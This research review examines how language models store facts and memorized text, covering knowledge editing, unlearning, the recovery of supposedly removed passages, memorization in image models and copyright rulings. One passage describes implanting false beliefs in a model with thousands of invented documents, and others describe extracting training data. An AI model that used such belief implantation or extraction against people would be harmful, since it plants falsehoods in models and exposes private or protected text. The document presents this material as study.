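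*Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to choose which layers to edit, but reports that training Qwen3 to follow instructions moved the tracing peak from layer 8 to layer 14. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) extends tracing to general rules and finds that the layers that matter depend on the form in which a rule appears, such as a formula or a description in words, so its editing method changes different layers for different forms. This finding is some evidence against the idea that a model has a single store of facts that doesn't depend on how people state them.

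Defenders of tracing make a reasonable case that it identifies a useful range of layers on average, but there is much weaker evidence that it can find where a particular fact is stored.

### Facts or word associations?

Another challenge is that the search for knowledge neurons also finds neurons for grammar. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the search to the rule that English speakers say "those horses" and not "that horses", which is about words rather than facts about the world. In BERT, the search found one neuron for plural words such as "these" and another for singular ones such as "this", in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts.

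When the researchers switched off the plural neuron, the model became less likely to use other plural words, such as "both" and "several", and also less likely to use "scattered". "Scattered" usually comes before plural nouns, but it doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to occur together, and not only the grammatical rule. Switching neurons off changed the model's final choice in at most 5.2% of the grammar examples.

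Niu and colleagues then tested ROME with questions that its original evaluation left out. They changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy" and still wrote that Ottawa was the capital of Canada's "federalist system of government". Another edit replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" in a sentence about treating a toothache. The model then recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. Over larger sets of facts, ROME almost always succeeded on the edited prompt but did much worse on reversed questions and synonyms.

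They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The plural neuron is good evidence that the search picks up word associations, but the failed edits are weaker evidence about what training had stored. ROME wrote the link between toothaches and lawyers, so the link may be narrow because of how ROME edits. The original model recommended a dentist for both "toothache" and "tooth pain", which suggests that the link it learned in training was less tied to one word.

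### How far does an edit spread?

Later studies have tested how far edits carry over to other questions, with mixed results. The easiest test is to reword the question. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, edited GPT-J at different depths and asked reworded questions about the edited facts. The model answered 80% to 93% of them correctly after edits in layer 5, depending on the set of questions, but only 28% to 32% after edits in layer 20. Edits in both layers nearly always succeeded on the original prompts, so testing only those prompts understates how much the choice of layer matters. He, Chen and colleagues think that rewording changes the subject's key so that it no longer matches the one ROME used, which would make the edit fail because of the arithmetic of the update.

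Newer methods, such as *EngramEdit* (2026), do better. EngramEdit writes its updates into a "conditional memory" of embeddings instead of an ordinary MLP matrix. It succeeds about as often as two rival methods on CounterFact's original prompts and much more often on reworded ones. Its edits also still worked after 5,000 further edits.

Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME changes a fact in only one direction. They say that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. If they are right, a failed reversal would suggest that even facts learned in training are somewhat tied to the order in which sentences present them, and it wouldn't distinguish those facts from edited ones. Niu and colleagues' example is also a hard test, because "Rome is the capital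 of" already has a true and very familiar ending.

Questions about an edited fact's logical consequences are a better test of whether the model can use that fact. He and colleagues used questions with two steps, such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the answer should change to France. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. With edits in layer 5, it got 28.3% of these questions right when the edited fact was the first step and 3.9% when it was the second.

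The difference fits earlier evidence that models compute the first step in lower layers and the second in higher ones. By the time the model has identified the building, it has passed layer 5 and can't use a new fact stored there about the building's location. Writing the same fact into six layers raised the average from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the model also gave the new answer where it didn't belong, and the share of similar subjects it still treated correctly fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

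Letting the model reason in writing makes a large difference. When the model wrote out each step, *EngramEdit* was nearly three times as accurate as the best rival on multi-step questions, and the advantage held for questions with four steps. But once the model has written "the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower", only a simple question remains, so this is a less demanding test of how well the network has absorbed the fact.

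Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more distant consequences. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one false fact at a time, 24 in all. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked whether the answers reflected the false temperature. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, did poorly on all three kinds of question. The comparison put AlphaEdit at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers had to break a detailed story about each fact into single-sentence edits.

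Training the model on 40,000 invented documents often worked. The documents, which included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, took the false fact for granted. The model then used the false fact in related tasks and usually defended it when another model argued against it. Documents of many kinds worked better than paraphrases of one description. The method was less reliable for blatant falsehoods. A model trained this way on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

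These results fit well with the distinction between memorized passages and learned concepts. Repeating one passage leads a model to memorize its wording, while training on many different documents that contain the same claim seems to give the model something it can use in new contexts. This training could change weights throughout the network, though, so its success doesn't show where the fact is stored.

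The editing experiments with text described here all used English prompts, so they don't show whether an edit carries over to other languages. Schut and colleagues found that the same layers matter for recalling capitals in several languages, which gives some reason to expect that it would. But ROME takes its key from the English name. If the model represents "Torre Eiffel" differently at the edited layer, the formula predicts that a question in Spanish will get only part of the change.

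### Is the old fact still there?

Researchers originally described ROME as rewriting a fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether the old fact was gone. Using 3,000 different edits, they searched for one small set of positions in the edited weight matrix that would undo each edit when set to zero. They then tried the same set on 1,700 edits to other facts.

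It reversed 68% to 82% of the new ROME edits, depending on the model, by setting 10% to 15% of the edited layer's weights to zero. For MEMIT, the figure was 70% to 78%. In most cases the model's top answer also returned to what it had been before the edit. The original answer must still have been available somewhere in the model in those cases, because setting weights to zero can't add an answer such as "Paris" to a network, and the researchers hadn't used these facts to choose which weights to remove.

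In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the new answer about 35 times as large as the usual contribution to a true one. Attention in later layers then picked up this signal and overrode the original fact, while the MLP layers after the edit behaved much as before. The edited model gave its new answers an average probability of 87%, while the original model gave the true answers an average of 4.5%. Keeping the chosen weights at zero during editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

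This would explain why edits often fail to change answers to related questions, since the rest of the network still processes the original fact. It also supports Hase and colleagues' suggestion that one layer can override others. Holmov and colleagues tested only ROME and MEMIT, so other methods may remove more of the original fact.

A fact can also disappear from a model's answers after ordinary training and still be in its weights. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on two groups of invented biographies and then only on new ones, which overlapped with the second group. The model's recall of the first group collapsed, then partly returned as training continued, although the model never saw those people again. Recall later declined slowly.

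Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the towers example. If all keys share a common part, training on new facts also moves the outputs for old facts towards the new answers, in proportion to that shared part. Because the old outputs all move together, this hides the old facts but leaves the differences between them intact. In a language model already trained in the ordinary way, removing one direction from each weight update brought old facts back. Changes that affected each fact differently caused the later decline and did more lasting damage.

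### What an edit can show about storage

A successful edit shows that changing certain weights is enough to change an answer, but not that those weights held the old answer, because an edit elsewhere might have worked just as well. For example, if editing one layer made the model output a different school for Harry Potter, that wouldn't show that the layer had contained anything from Rowling's book.

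Tests of generalization are more informative, but mainly about what the edit added. If an edited model handles reworded prompts but misses the new fact's consequences, the association it learned isn't tied to one sentence but is still narrower than a fact should be. The original knowledge may have been broader. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, a model could use false facts learned from documents much more widely than those inserted with AlphaEdit, so a network can evidently hold facts in a more general form than these editing methods produce.

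Controlling the training itself would give better evidence of where training puts a fact. Huang and colleagues did this for passages by allowing only some of a model's weights to learn. Researchers could do the same with an invented fact, presenting it to one copy of the model in a single repeated sentence and to another in many different documents. They could then compare which weights each copy needed to learn the fact and how well each could use it.

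## Can memorized text be removed, or kept apart from the start?

If a network stored the wording of a novel in a separate part, deleting that part would remove only the wording. The model could still describe the plot, recite other books and write as well as before. Research on unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular content, tests this prediction, although its usual aim is practical, such as protecting privacy or answering a copyright complaint. Ideally, the model would end up as if it had never been trained on the text.

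### Training in reverse

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the model's error on a text. Gradient ascent adjusts them the other way, so that the text becomes less likely. This can easily damage everything else the model does, so researchers often continue ordinary training on other text at the same time:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\big[(1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_{\text{keep}} - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}\big]$$

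Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $\alpha$ sets how much the step favours forgetting.

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, worked out when such steps succeed. They start from a fully trained model, move its weights slightly, and ask whether the displacement grows or shrinks. In a single direction, each step multiplies it by

$$1 - \eta(1-\alpha)\,c_{\text{keep}} + \eta\,\alpha\,c_{\text{forget}}$$

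where each $c$ is the curvature of the error for that set of texts. Take $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$. If both sets have a curvature of 2, the factor is 0.92, so the weights drift back to where they were and the model forgets nothing. If only the unwanted text has any curvature in that direction, the factor is 1.06, and the weights move further away with every step.

A text should therefore be easy to forget if it relies on directions of its own. Chang and Khanna proved a version of this for a small image classifier, which forgets more easily when it has had to memorize more noise. Their result may not carry over to a page of a novel, which isn't much like noise.

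*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) reports a similar result in language models. The researchers trained a model on about 20,000 short children's stories, plus 100 others repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the repeated text and switched them off. Removing the random strings did fairly little damage to the rest of the model, but the ordinary stories were much harder to remove without damaging it.

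In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tried unlearning on real songs and books. For each of six models, they chose 50 works that the model could partly recite and searched a large collection of training text for matching documents. They then used those documents to make the model forget the works, with a method related to gradient ascent. The table shows how many passages stopped being extractable, by the same 0.1% threshold as in the book studies.

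| Model | Fewer passages from the 50 works | Fewer passages from other works | Change on questions about the works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.3% | 38.4% | −2.3 points |
| OLMo 3 32B | 43.1% | 30.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 51.2% | −0.4 points |
| Average of all six | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 points |

On average, the models lost slightly more text from the works they weren't meant to forget than from the works they were. But they could still answer nearly as many questions about the content as before, such as where the Dursleys make Harry sleep. The retained answers are some evidence that wording and content are separable, and the loss of other works' text is evidence against each work's wording being stored in its own place. The evidence for separability would be stronger if the models had forgotten more, and they may have learned some of the answers from reviews.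 When Jha and colleagues trained directly on the passages used in the test, the models lost almost all of the targeted text, but they also lost much of the other text, and some lost general ability.

It is also hard to say which documents a model learned a work from. Parts of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents in one training collection. Jha and colleagues found the song in a computer program, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Text that matches a work may also come from somewhere else. About a fifth of a recent song by The Weeknd matches text in a collection that predates it, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

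### Switching off weights and attention heads

Another approach is to find the weights a model uses to recite memorized text and set them to zero. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, compared 17 ways of reducing memorization, five of them new. One of these, Subnet, learns a mask that marks every weight as "keep" or "drop" to find a small set of weights that matter for given memorized passages. Many of those weights also matter for other text, so BalancedSubnet adds a penalty for choosing them.

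The penalty greatly reduced the harm to the model's predictions on other text. Pythia 2.8B originally reproduced 53.5% of the test passages, and either mask cut this to between 9% and 10%. With Subnet, perplexity on other text rose from 21.98 to 30.08, which means the average probability of the correct token fell by about 27%. With BalancedSubnet, perplexity rose only to 23.02, and the probability fell by less than 5%. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, BalancedSubnet cut the share of passages reproduced from 89.3% to 6.5%, and the probability fell by about 14%.

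Removing selected weights can stop most of the recitation while doing only moderate harm. But the choice of weights depends on a list of quotations to suppress, and BalancedSubnet did much worse than curvature-based removal on quotations that weren't on the list.

Sakarvadia and colleagues also removed memorized sequences from a small language model just by training it further on other text. This improved the model's predictions but took about an hour, compared with a minute and a half for BalancedSubnet. The result fits Eichin and colleagues' finding that other training data steadily weakens the memory of recited passages.

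Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed attention heads without using any list of passages. They gave each head a switch $g$, which is 1 if the head stays on and 0 if it doesn't, and searched for settings that make this quantity small:

$$\max(0,\; L_{\text{pruned}} - L_{\text{original}}) + \lambda \sum g$$

The first term is zero as long as the pruned model predicts ordinary text at least as well as the original. The second, in which $\lambda$ is a small constant, rewards switching off more heads. (In practice, the search uses a smooth version of $g$.)

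In GPT-2 XL, this removed 729 of the 1,200 heads. The number of passages the model recited fell from 5,540 to 473, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 heads at random reduced recitation further, to 330 passages, but raised perplexity to 146.82. So the choice of heads matters, but the researchers chose them using the same kind of text, and the improvement in perplexity may not extend to other tasks.

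When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose heads with a different benchmark, they got a different set of 558, and removing those also reduced recitation, to 1,133 passages. They conclude that memorization is spread across the attention heads. This agrees with Eichin and colleagues, who found no single decisive head in models of this size. But the heads might not store the passages. Before pruning, Pythia 2.8B typically gave the most likely token about 6,600 times the probability of the second most likely on memorized text. After pruning, the ratio was about 37, while on other text it hardly changed. With a smaller ratio, the model is more likely to get a token wrong and fail an exact-match test. The researchers acknowledge that the MLP layers could still hold the whole passage.

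### No longer produced, or no longer held?

A model can stop producing a passage that its weights still hold. The clearest example is a method that leaves the weights alone. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question. For each token $x_t$, they calculate

$$\omega_t = \log p_{\text{model}}(x_t) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t)$$

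where both probabilities depend on the preceding text. In a memorized sentence that gives Alice's phone number, both models expect "is" after "phone number", so $\omega_t$ is near zero there. It is high for the digits, which only the first model has learned. Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, the top tenth of tokens accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive difference. This supports Huang and colleagues' suggestion that a model memorizes only some tokens of a passage.

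The researchers then train a probe to recognise the activations at such tokens. As the model writes, they change an activation only if the probe's output is above a threshold. This reduces recitation about as well as some methods that change the weights. But anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the correction, and it will recite the text again. Such a method might satisfy a court order to stop displaying song lyrics, but perhaps not an order to stop storing them.

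Methods that change the weights should do better, and Huang and colleagues tested whether they do. They took GPT-Neo 125M and used gradient ascent, a version of it that changes only a few weights, and neuron pruning to make it forget memorized passages. Each passage had a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation. They then tried about 1,000 variations of each prompt, either shifting where it began or ended or replacing a word with a similar one. These are the average numbers of tokens that the model still reproduced:

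| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Gradient ascent on a few weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the two gradient methods, the share of passages the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%. The averages somewhat exaggerate the effect, because they use the best result from many prompts, and some of the shifted prompts include the first few tokens of the continuation. But a model is very unlikely to produce 50 correct tokens by chance, so the weights must still have held most of those passages. Neuron pruning held up better, but the pruned model often responded to the altered prompts with repetitive text, so pruning had removed more than the passage.

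Another way to check whether a text remains in the weights is to retrain the model briefly. If the text returns much faster than a model could learn it from scratch, the weights probably still held most of it. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, found that fewer than ten training steps could reverse gradient-based unlearning of the *Harry Potter* books. The same retraining didn't restore the books in a model designed to keep sources apart, which suggests that ten steps are too few to teach them from scratch. Earlier work they cite found that even storing the weights less precisely, as companies do to make models cheaper to run, can bring back supposedly unlearned information.

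### Do a few neurons hold an image?

Image generators seemed at first to offer a much clearer case of a memory stored in its own place. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) studied 500 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces all or part of a training image. They searched the layers that pass information from the prompt to the picture for neurons that were unusually active on these prompts. They switched these neurons off, then switched each back on in turn and kept only those that made a difference.

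For images that the model copied exactly, the median number of neurons responsible was four. A single neuron was enough for 28 of the prompts, and two neurons, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the exact copies. Switching off a prompt's neurons cut the similarity between the output and the original image from 0.83 to 0.09. The quality of other pictures barely changed, even with 750 neurons off. These results are very close to what the prediction requires.

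A year later, some of the same researchers showed that the edited model could still produce the images. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) searched for other inputs that would reproduce them, using the lists of numbers into which the model converts a prompt rather than written prompts. After the NeMo edit, the original prompts still reproduced 20% of the images, and the new inputs reproduced 99%. Wanda, another method that removes selected weights, appeared to have eliminated every copy, but the new inputs reproduced 72%.

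Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough search could force a model to draw any picture, memorized or not. The same search reproduced almost none of the images that the model hadn't memorized, and reproducing one took more than ten times as many steps. The edited models must therefore have kept the memorized images, and NeMo had removed only the link from the usual prompt to those images.

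Hintersdorf and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that the neurons NeMo finds trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. The agreement between those neurons and the heads in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* may show only that both methods find the same trigger.

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorization in these models isn't local. They found 100 widely scattered inputs that all produced the same image, yet their activations differed about as much as activations for different images do. The weights that NeMo and Wanda selected also varied with the input. This is good evidence that a model can produce the same image in many ways, but weaker evidence about where the image is stored, because they compared activations only at the first step of generation. The activations could still converge later.

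Their own removal method retrains all of the model's weights to produce similar but different pictures for the inputs they found. Afterwards, only 2% of the images could be recovered, and general image quality improved slightly. Training a small set of added weights instead didn't work. An image can therefore be removed without ruining the model, but apparently not by deleting a few neurons.

### Giving each text its own neurons

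Because removing memorized text after training is so difficult, some researchers try to control where a model stores it during training. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal and colleagues tested a simple method that lets repeated texts change only a reserved set of neurons and lets all other texts change the rest. The model learned less well because the repeated texts never changed most of its neurons. Removing the reserved neurons also harmed its predictions on new text, and the harm grew with training, because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

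Their alternative, MemSinks, works as follows:

1. In each MLP layer, 70% of the neurons are shared, and every text uses them. The other 30% form a pool of "sinks".
2. Every text has an identifier, which determines a fixed selection of sinks, about 30% of the pool. The same text gets the same selection each time it appears.
3. When the model trains on a text, the shared neurons and that text's sinks are on, and all the other sinks are off.
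4. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

This procedure relies on forgetting, without specifying what the model should memorize. Between two appearances of a story, the shared neurons learn from every other text, which partly erases what they had learned about the story's exact wording. The story's sinks are off for most of that time, so they keep more of that wording. Once the sinks predict it well, the error on the story is small, and the shared neurons get little training signal to relearn it. The shared neurons retain general patterns of English because almost every text reinforces them. They also don't come to depend on the sinks, because the sinks are off so often.

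The selections overlap, so each story shares its neurons with others. The method still worked fairly well in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on one and two billion tokens. With the sinks switched off, the models predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models trained on the same repeated data, and at least as well as models that saw each story only once. An ordinary model's error was about 200 times lower on the repeated stories than on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of that gap.

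Switching off the sinks can stop recitation even if it closes only half the gap in error between memorized and new stories. Suppose the error per token is 2 on new stories and 0.01 on memorized ones, and switching off the sinks raises the second figure to 1. The chance of producing a particular 50-token memorized passage would then be $e^{-50}$, or about $10^{-22}$, which is too low for anyone to extract it. But it would still be much higher than the $e^{-100}$ for a passage of the same length from a new story, so the shared neurons would still hold a good deal of information about the memorized text.

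MemSinks also requires identifiers showing which texts are copies of each other. It still worked when up to 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%. Correct identifiers would be hard to supply for a song whose lyrics are scattered across news reports and computer programs. In Sakarvadia and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method that also reserved weights for individual examples prevented memorization, but the language model didn't learn ordinary text either.

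The 2026 successor, which Ghosal and colleagues call NULLs (for "natively unlearnable" language models), assigns sinks by source. They trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of those sinks. Two articles would share only one or two sinks on average, and the number of possible selections is practically unlimited. To make the model forget an article, the researchers switch from its sinks to those of the most similar article.

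They tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions about facts from the articles. The model retained facts that appeared in several articles but lost most of those found only in the forgotten article, except for some it could infer from elsewhere. A model retrained without the article showed the same pattern. Gradient ascent, by contrast, damaged related facts about as quickly as the ones it was meant to remove. On standard benchmarks, the NULLs model matched an ordinary transformer.

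These designs show that a transformer can learn general patterns about as well when much of its memorized text is kept apart, though they don't show where an ordinary model keeps a passage. Learning language therefore doesn't require mixing general patterns with memorized text. The mixing seems to come from ordinary training. Under simplifying assumptions, Ghosal and colleagues proved that training favors reusing general features to memorize a natural text, even when separate features are available. This fits the trouble researchers have had removing passages cleanly from existing models.

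Even where the separation works, it divides what is specific to one article from what many articles share, not wording from ideas. If only one Wikipedia article reports a fact, the fact goes into that article's sinks along with its sentences, although copyright protects at most the sentences. A sentence that many articles quote would probably end up in the shared neurons.

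## Is a memorized text in the weights a copy in law?

Judges have already had to decide whether models contain copies of the works in their training data, though researchers still can't identify the exact weights that hold a page of *Harry Potter*. Courts in London and Munich ruled on this question within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached opposite results.

The question matters even if a company's chatbot never outputs copyrighted text. As Lemley and Cooper explain, if the weights contain what the law counts as a copy of a novel, the company infringed copyright by making the model, unless a defence such as fair use applies. Anyone who downloads the weights then makes another copy. For an open model such as Llama 3.1 70B, that could include every business that has installed it. If the weights don't contain a copy, authors can sue only over the copying done for training and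 over what the model produces, and a company can reduce the risk from output by filtering it.

### What the statute requires

Under section 101 of the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. Most of this definition is easy to apply to a model. The disk that holds the weights is a material object, and the weights stay the same between uses, so their contents last for more than a transitory time. A person can't read a novel by looking at the weights, but that doesn't matter, because people also need a machine to read an e-book stored on a disk.

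The hard question is whether the weights contain the work. Lemley and Cooper read the statute as requiring actual storage of the work, not just the potential to generate it.

They also found the wording of the Act a poor guide, because it contradicts itself. It defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed, but counts a work as fixed only if this is done "by or under the authority of the author". Under a literal reading, a pirated DVD isn't a copy, because the author never authorized it, and nobody could infringe by making one. Courts have always ignored this problem, but it means that judges will probably have to look at the purpose of the law as well as its text.

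In the EU, Article 2 of a 2001 directive gives authors control over "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". Szpunar (2026) quotes it in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, his advice to the EU's highest court on its first case about generative AI.

### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT produced the lyrics largely word for word when users asked for them with simple prompts. OpenAI replied that its models don't store particular texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

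The court sided with GEMA on both points. It compared the output with the original lyrics and concluded that the model had memorized them, because they were too long and complex to match by chance. According to Haviv and colleagues, the court relied heavily on computer science research into memorization. It then held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights and that this was a reproduction under the directive. It didn't matter to the judges that the weights encode probabilities, because the directive covers reproduction in any form and people can perceive the lyrics with technical help.

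The finding that the model memorized the lyrics is sound. Researchers make the same inference from a long exact match when the prompt doesn't contain the text. The legal conclusion that information in the weights counts as a reproduction is more controversial. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court stretched the word "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope and undermined the EU's exception for text and data mining. That exception allows people to copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them for patterns and trends. If memorization is an accidental side effect of such analysis, a model's developer could lose the exception without having meant to keep anything. The court reasoned that the exception covers assembling a training dataset, but not keeping whole lyrics in the finished model, because the analysis doesn't require keeping them.

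### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

In the English case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over its image model, Stable Diffusion. Getty had no evidence that Stability trained the model in the UK, so it dropped its claim about training. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

Under English law, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this test even if the model kept none of Getty's photographs. The High Court accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an "article". But it held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, and found that Stable Diffusion never had.

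Haviv and colleagues point out that this court relied on technical experts. According to the judgment, the weights don't directly store the pixel values of the training images, and one image has only a limited effect on them. Getty got the model to produce its trademark by using prompts that copied the grammar and structure of real Getty captions. But the mark appears on a great many pictures, so this is evidence that the model memorized the mark, not that it memorized any one photograph.

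The experts' description is true of a typical training image. Lemley and Cooper quote Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who said in 2022 that the company had squeezed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That averages one or two bytes per image, far too little to hold a picture. However, an early version of Stable Diffusion evidently held much more than two bytes about some of the copied images that Hintersdorf and colleagues studied.

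The High Court didn't have to decide whether one of those pictures would be a copy, because Getty's argument didn't depend on the model storing anything. The two rulings therefore conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich judges had evidence that particular works came out of the model, while the London judge had a model that, on the evidence in that case, stored none of the works in dispute. The courts still seem to disagree about what form a copy can take. If weights had to store pixels or words *directly* to count as a copy, no neural network would ever contain one, and the Munich court would reject that requirement.

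### Appeals and newer cases

Neither ruling is final. Lemley and Cooper describe the GEMA decision as under appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal in London was due to hear Getty's appeal in 2026.

GEMA has won most of a second case, against the American music generator Suno, according to a news agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung (*KI und Urheberrechte*, 31 July 2026). Conventus Law lists four acts that the Munich court prohibited for six compositions, including reproduction through memorization in the model. The judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, formats that discard some detail to save space, and considered research on extracting training data from models (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).

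The Suno ruling extends the reasoning of the OpenAI case from a chatbot to a music generator. The same chamber decided both cases, so the Suno ruling isn't independent support for that reasoning. The judges applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected Suno's fair use defence, though their decision doesn't bind any American court. They treated memorization in the model as a separate act that took place in Germany.

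The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for Germany and the other member states, but it may not do so in its first generative AI case. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over Gemini. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether training on press articles infringes publishers' rights, and whether the chatbot's answers do. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the court on the case, recommended that the judges decline to answer the questions about training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he didn't consider training an "online use" of a press article, which the publishers' special right covers.

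Szpunar discusses training and the trained model anyway, but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar thinks the text and data mining exception usually covers training if the developer had lawful access to the works. His opinion isn't a judgment, but the court often follows such advice.

The part of the case that Szpunar considers relevant is about Gemini finding articles on the web and using them to answer a question. He thinks this may infringe publishers' rights, an opinion that Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) described as a setback for Google. But the model gets the article when the user asks the question, so it doesn't have to recall it from its weights. A ruling on this use could therefore leave the legal status of memorized text unchanged.

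### The position in the United States

Lemley and Cooper summarize the US Copyright Office's view, from a 2025 report on AI training, as follows: weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is also a fixed copy. They note that the Office cited no case in support. The argument also assumes the point in dispute, because the stability of the weights means that any novel they contain is fixed, but doesn't show that they contain one.

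More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI were pending in August 2026, but no American court had decided whether a model is a copy of a work it memorized. The closest decisions concern derivative works, such as translations and film adaptations. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors argued that the Llama models were derivative works because they couldn't function without information taken from the authors' books. The judge called this "nonsensical". Courts require a derivative work to be substantially similar to protected expression in the original, and training a language model on a novel doesn't by itself make the whole model similar to the novel. An author who could show that the model had memorized most of the novel would have a different argument.

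Even then, the company could claim fair use. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, a proposed brief in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI, Sag (2026) argues that training is highly transformative, meaning that it uses the works for a very different purpose. He thinks the court should judge this by what the models output under realistic conditions. A passage that only a determined researcher can extract might then matter little to the fair use claim, whether or not the weights contain it.

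### Memorized text as a file

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorized text is in the model the way files are in a computer. They say a model has memorized a particular training text only if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that text. Learning Rowling's themes or a few facts about Hogwarts doesn't meet this definition.

Much of their argument is about cause and effect. A model can recite a passage only because training has already changed its weights, so they call recitation a symptom of memorization, not its cause. If a model recites a chapter on Tuesday and its weights haven't changed since Monday, then the weights already held on Monday whatever made the recitation possible, and the user's prompt didn't put it there.

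They also reject the comparison with a video recorder, which can copy one programme as easily as another. A model produces some texts much better than others, and the ones it has memorized are among those it produces best. This makes it harder for a company to present its model as a neutral machine that users misuse.

People who make this argument often compare the model to a compressed file. A JPEG discards detail from a photograph, but lawyers would still call the file at least a partial copy. The writer Ted Chiang has called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web, and Cooper and Grimmelmann add that some parts of it aren't blurry, because the model stores certain texts exactly.

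Matthew Sag thinks the word "compression" misleads people, and in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* he writes of a "fallacy of compression". To most people, compressing a song means making an MP3, which plays back that song every time. Computer scientists use the word more broadly, for the saving in bits that Morris and colleagues measured. In this sense, a language model compresses even a book published after its training, because it can predict ordinary English. So a model that compresses text doesn't necessarily contain any particular book.

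That is a good objection to using compression as an argument about the whole model, but it is weaker for a text the model can recite. Lemley and Cooper reply that Sag accepts that some memorization matters to copyright, and in those cases the compression has preserved enough to recover the text. The Munich court's comparison with MP3s is therefore reasonable for songs that Suno's model can reproduce, but it would be far too broad if applied to every recording in the training data.

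### How easily the work comes out

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a functional approach and find a copy only if it is straightforward to get the work out. This is a prediction about current law, and they consider the result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley previously represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits they discuss, and had no clients as of July 2026.)

They start from how much of the text the user has to supply. Microsoft Word can produce all seven *Harry Potter* books, but only if the user types them in, so it would be absurd to say that Word contains them. To retrieve a document stored on a computer, the user needs only its file name. Llama 3.1 70B is much closer to the second case, since it can produce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from a short piece of its opening.

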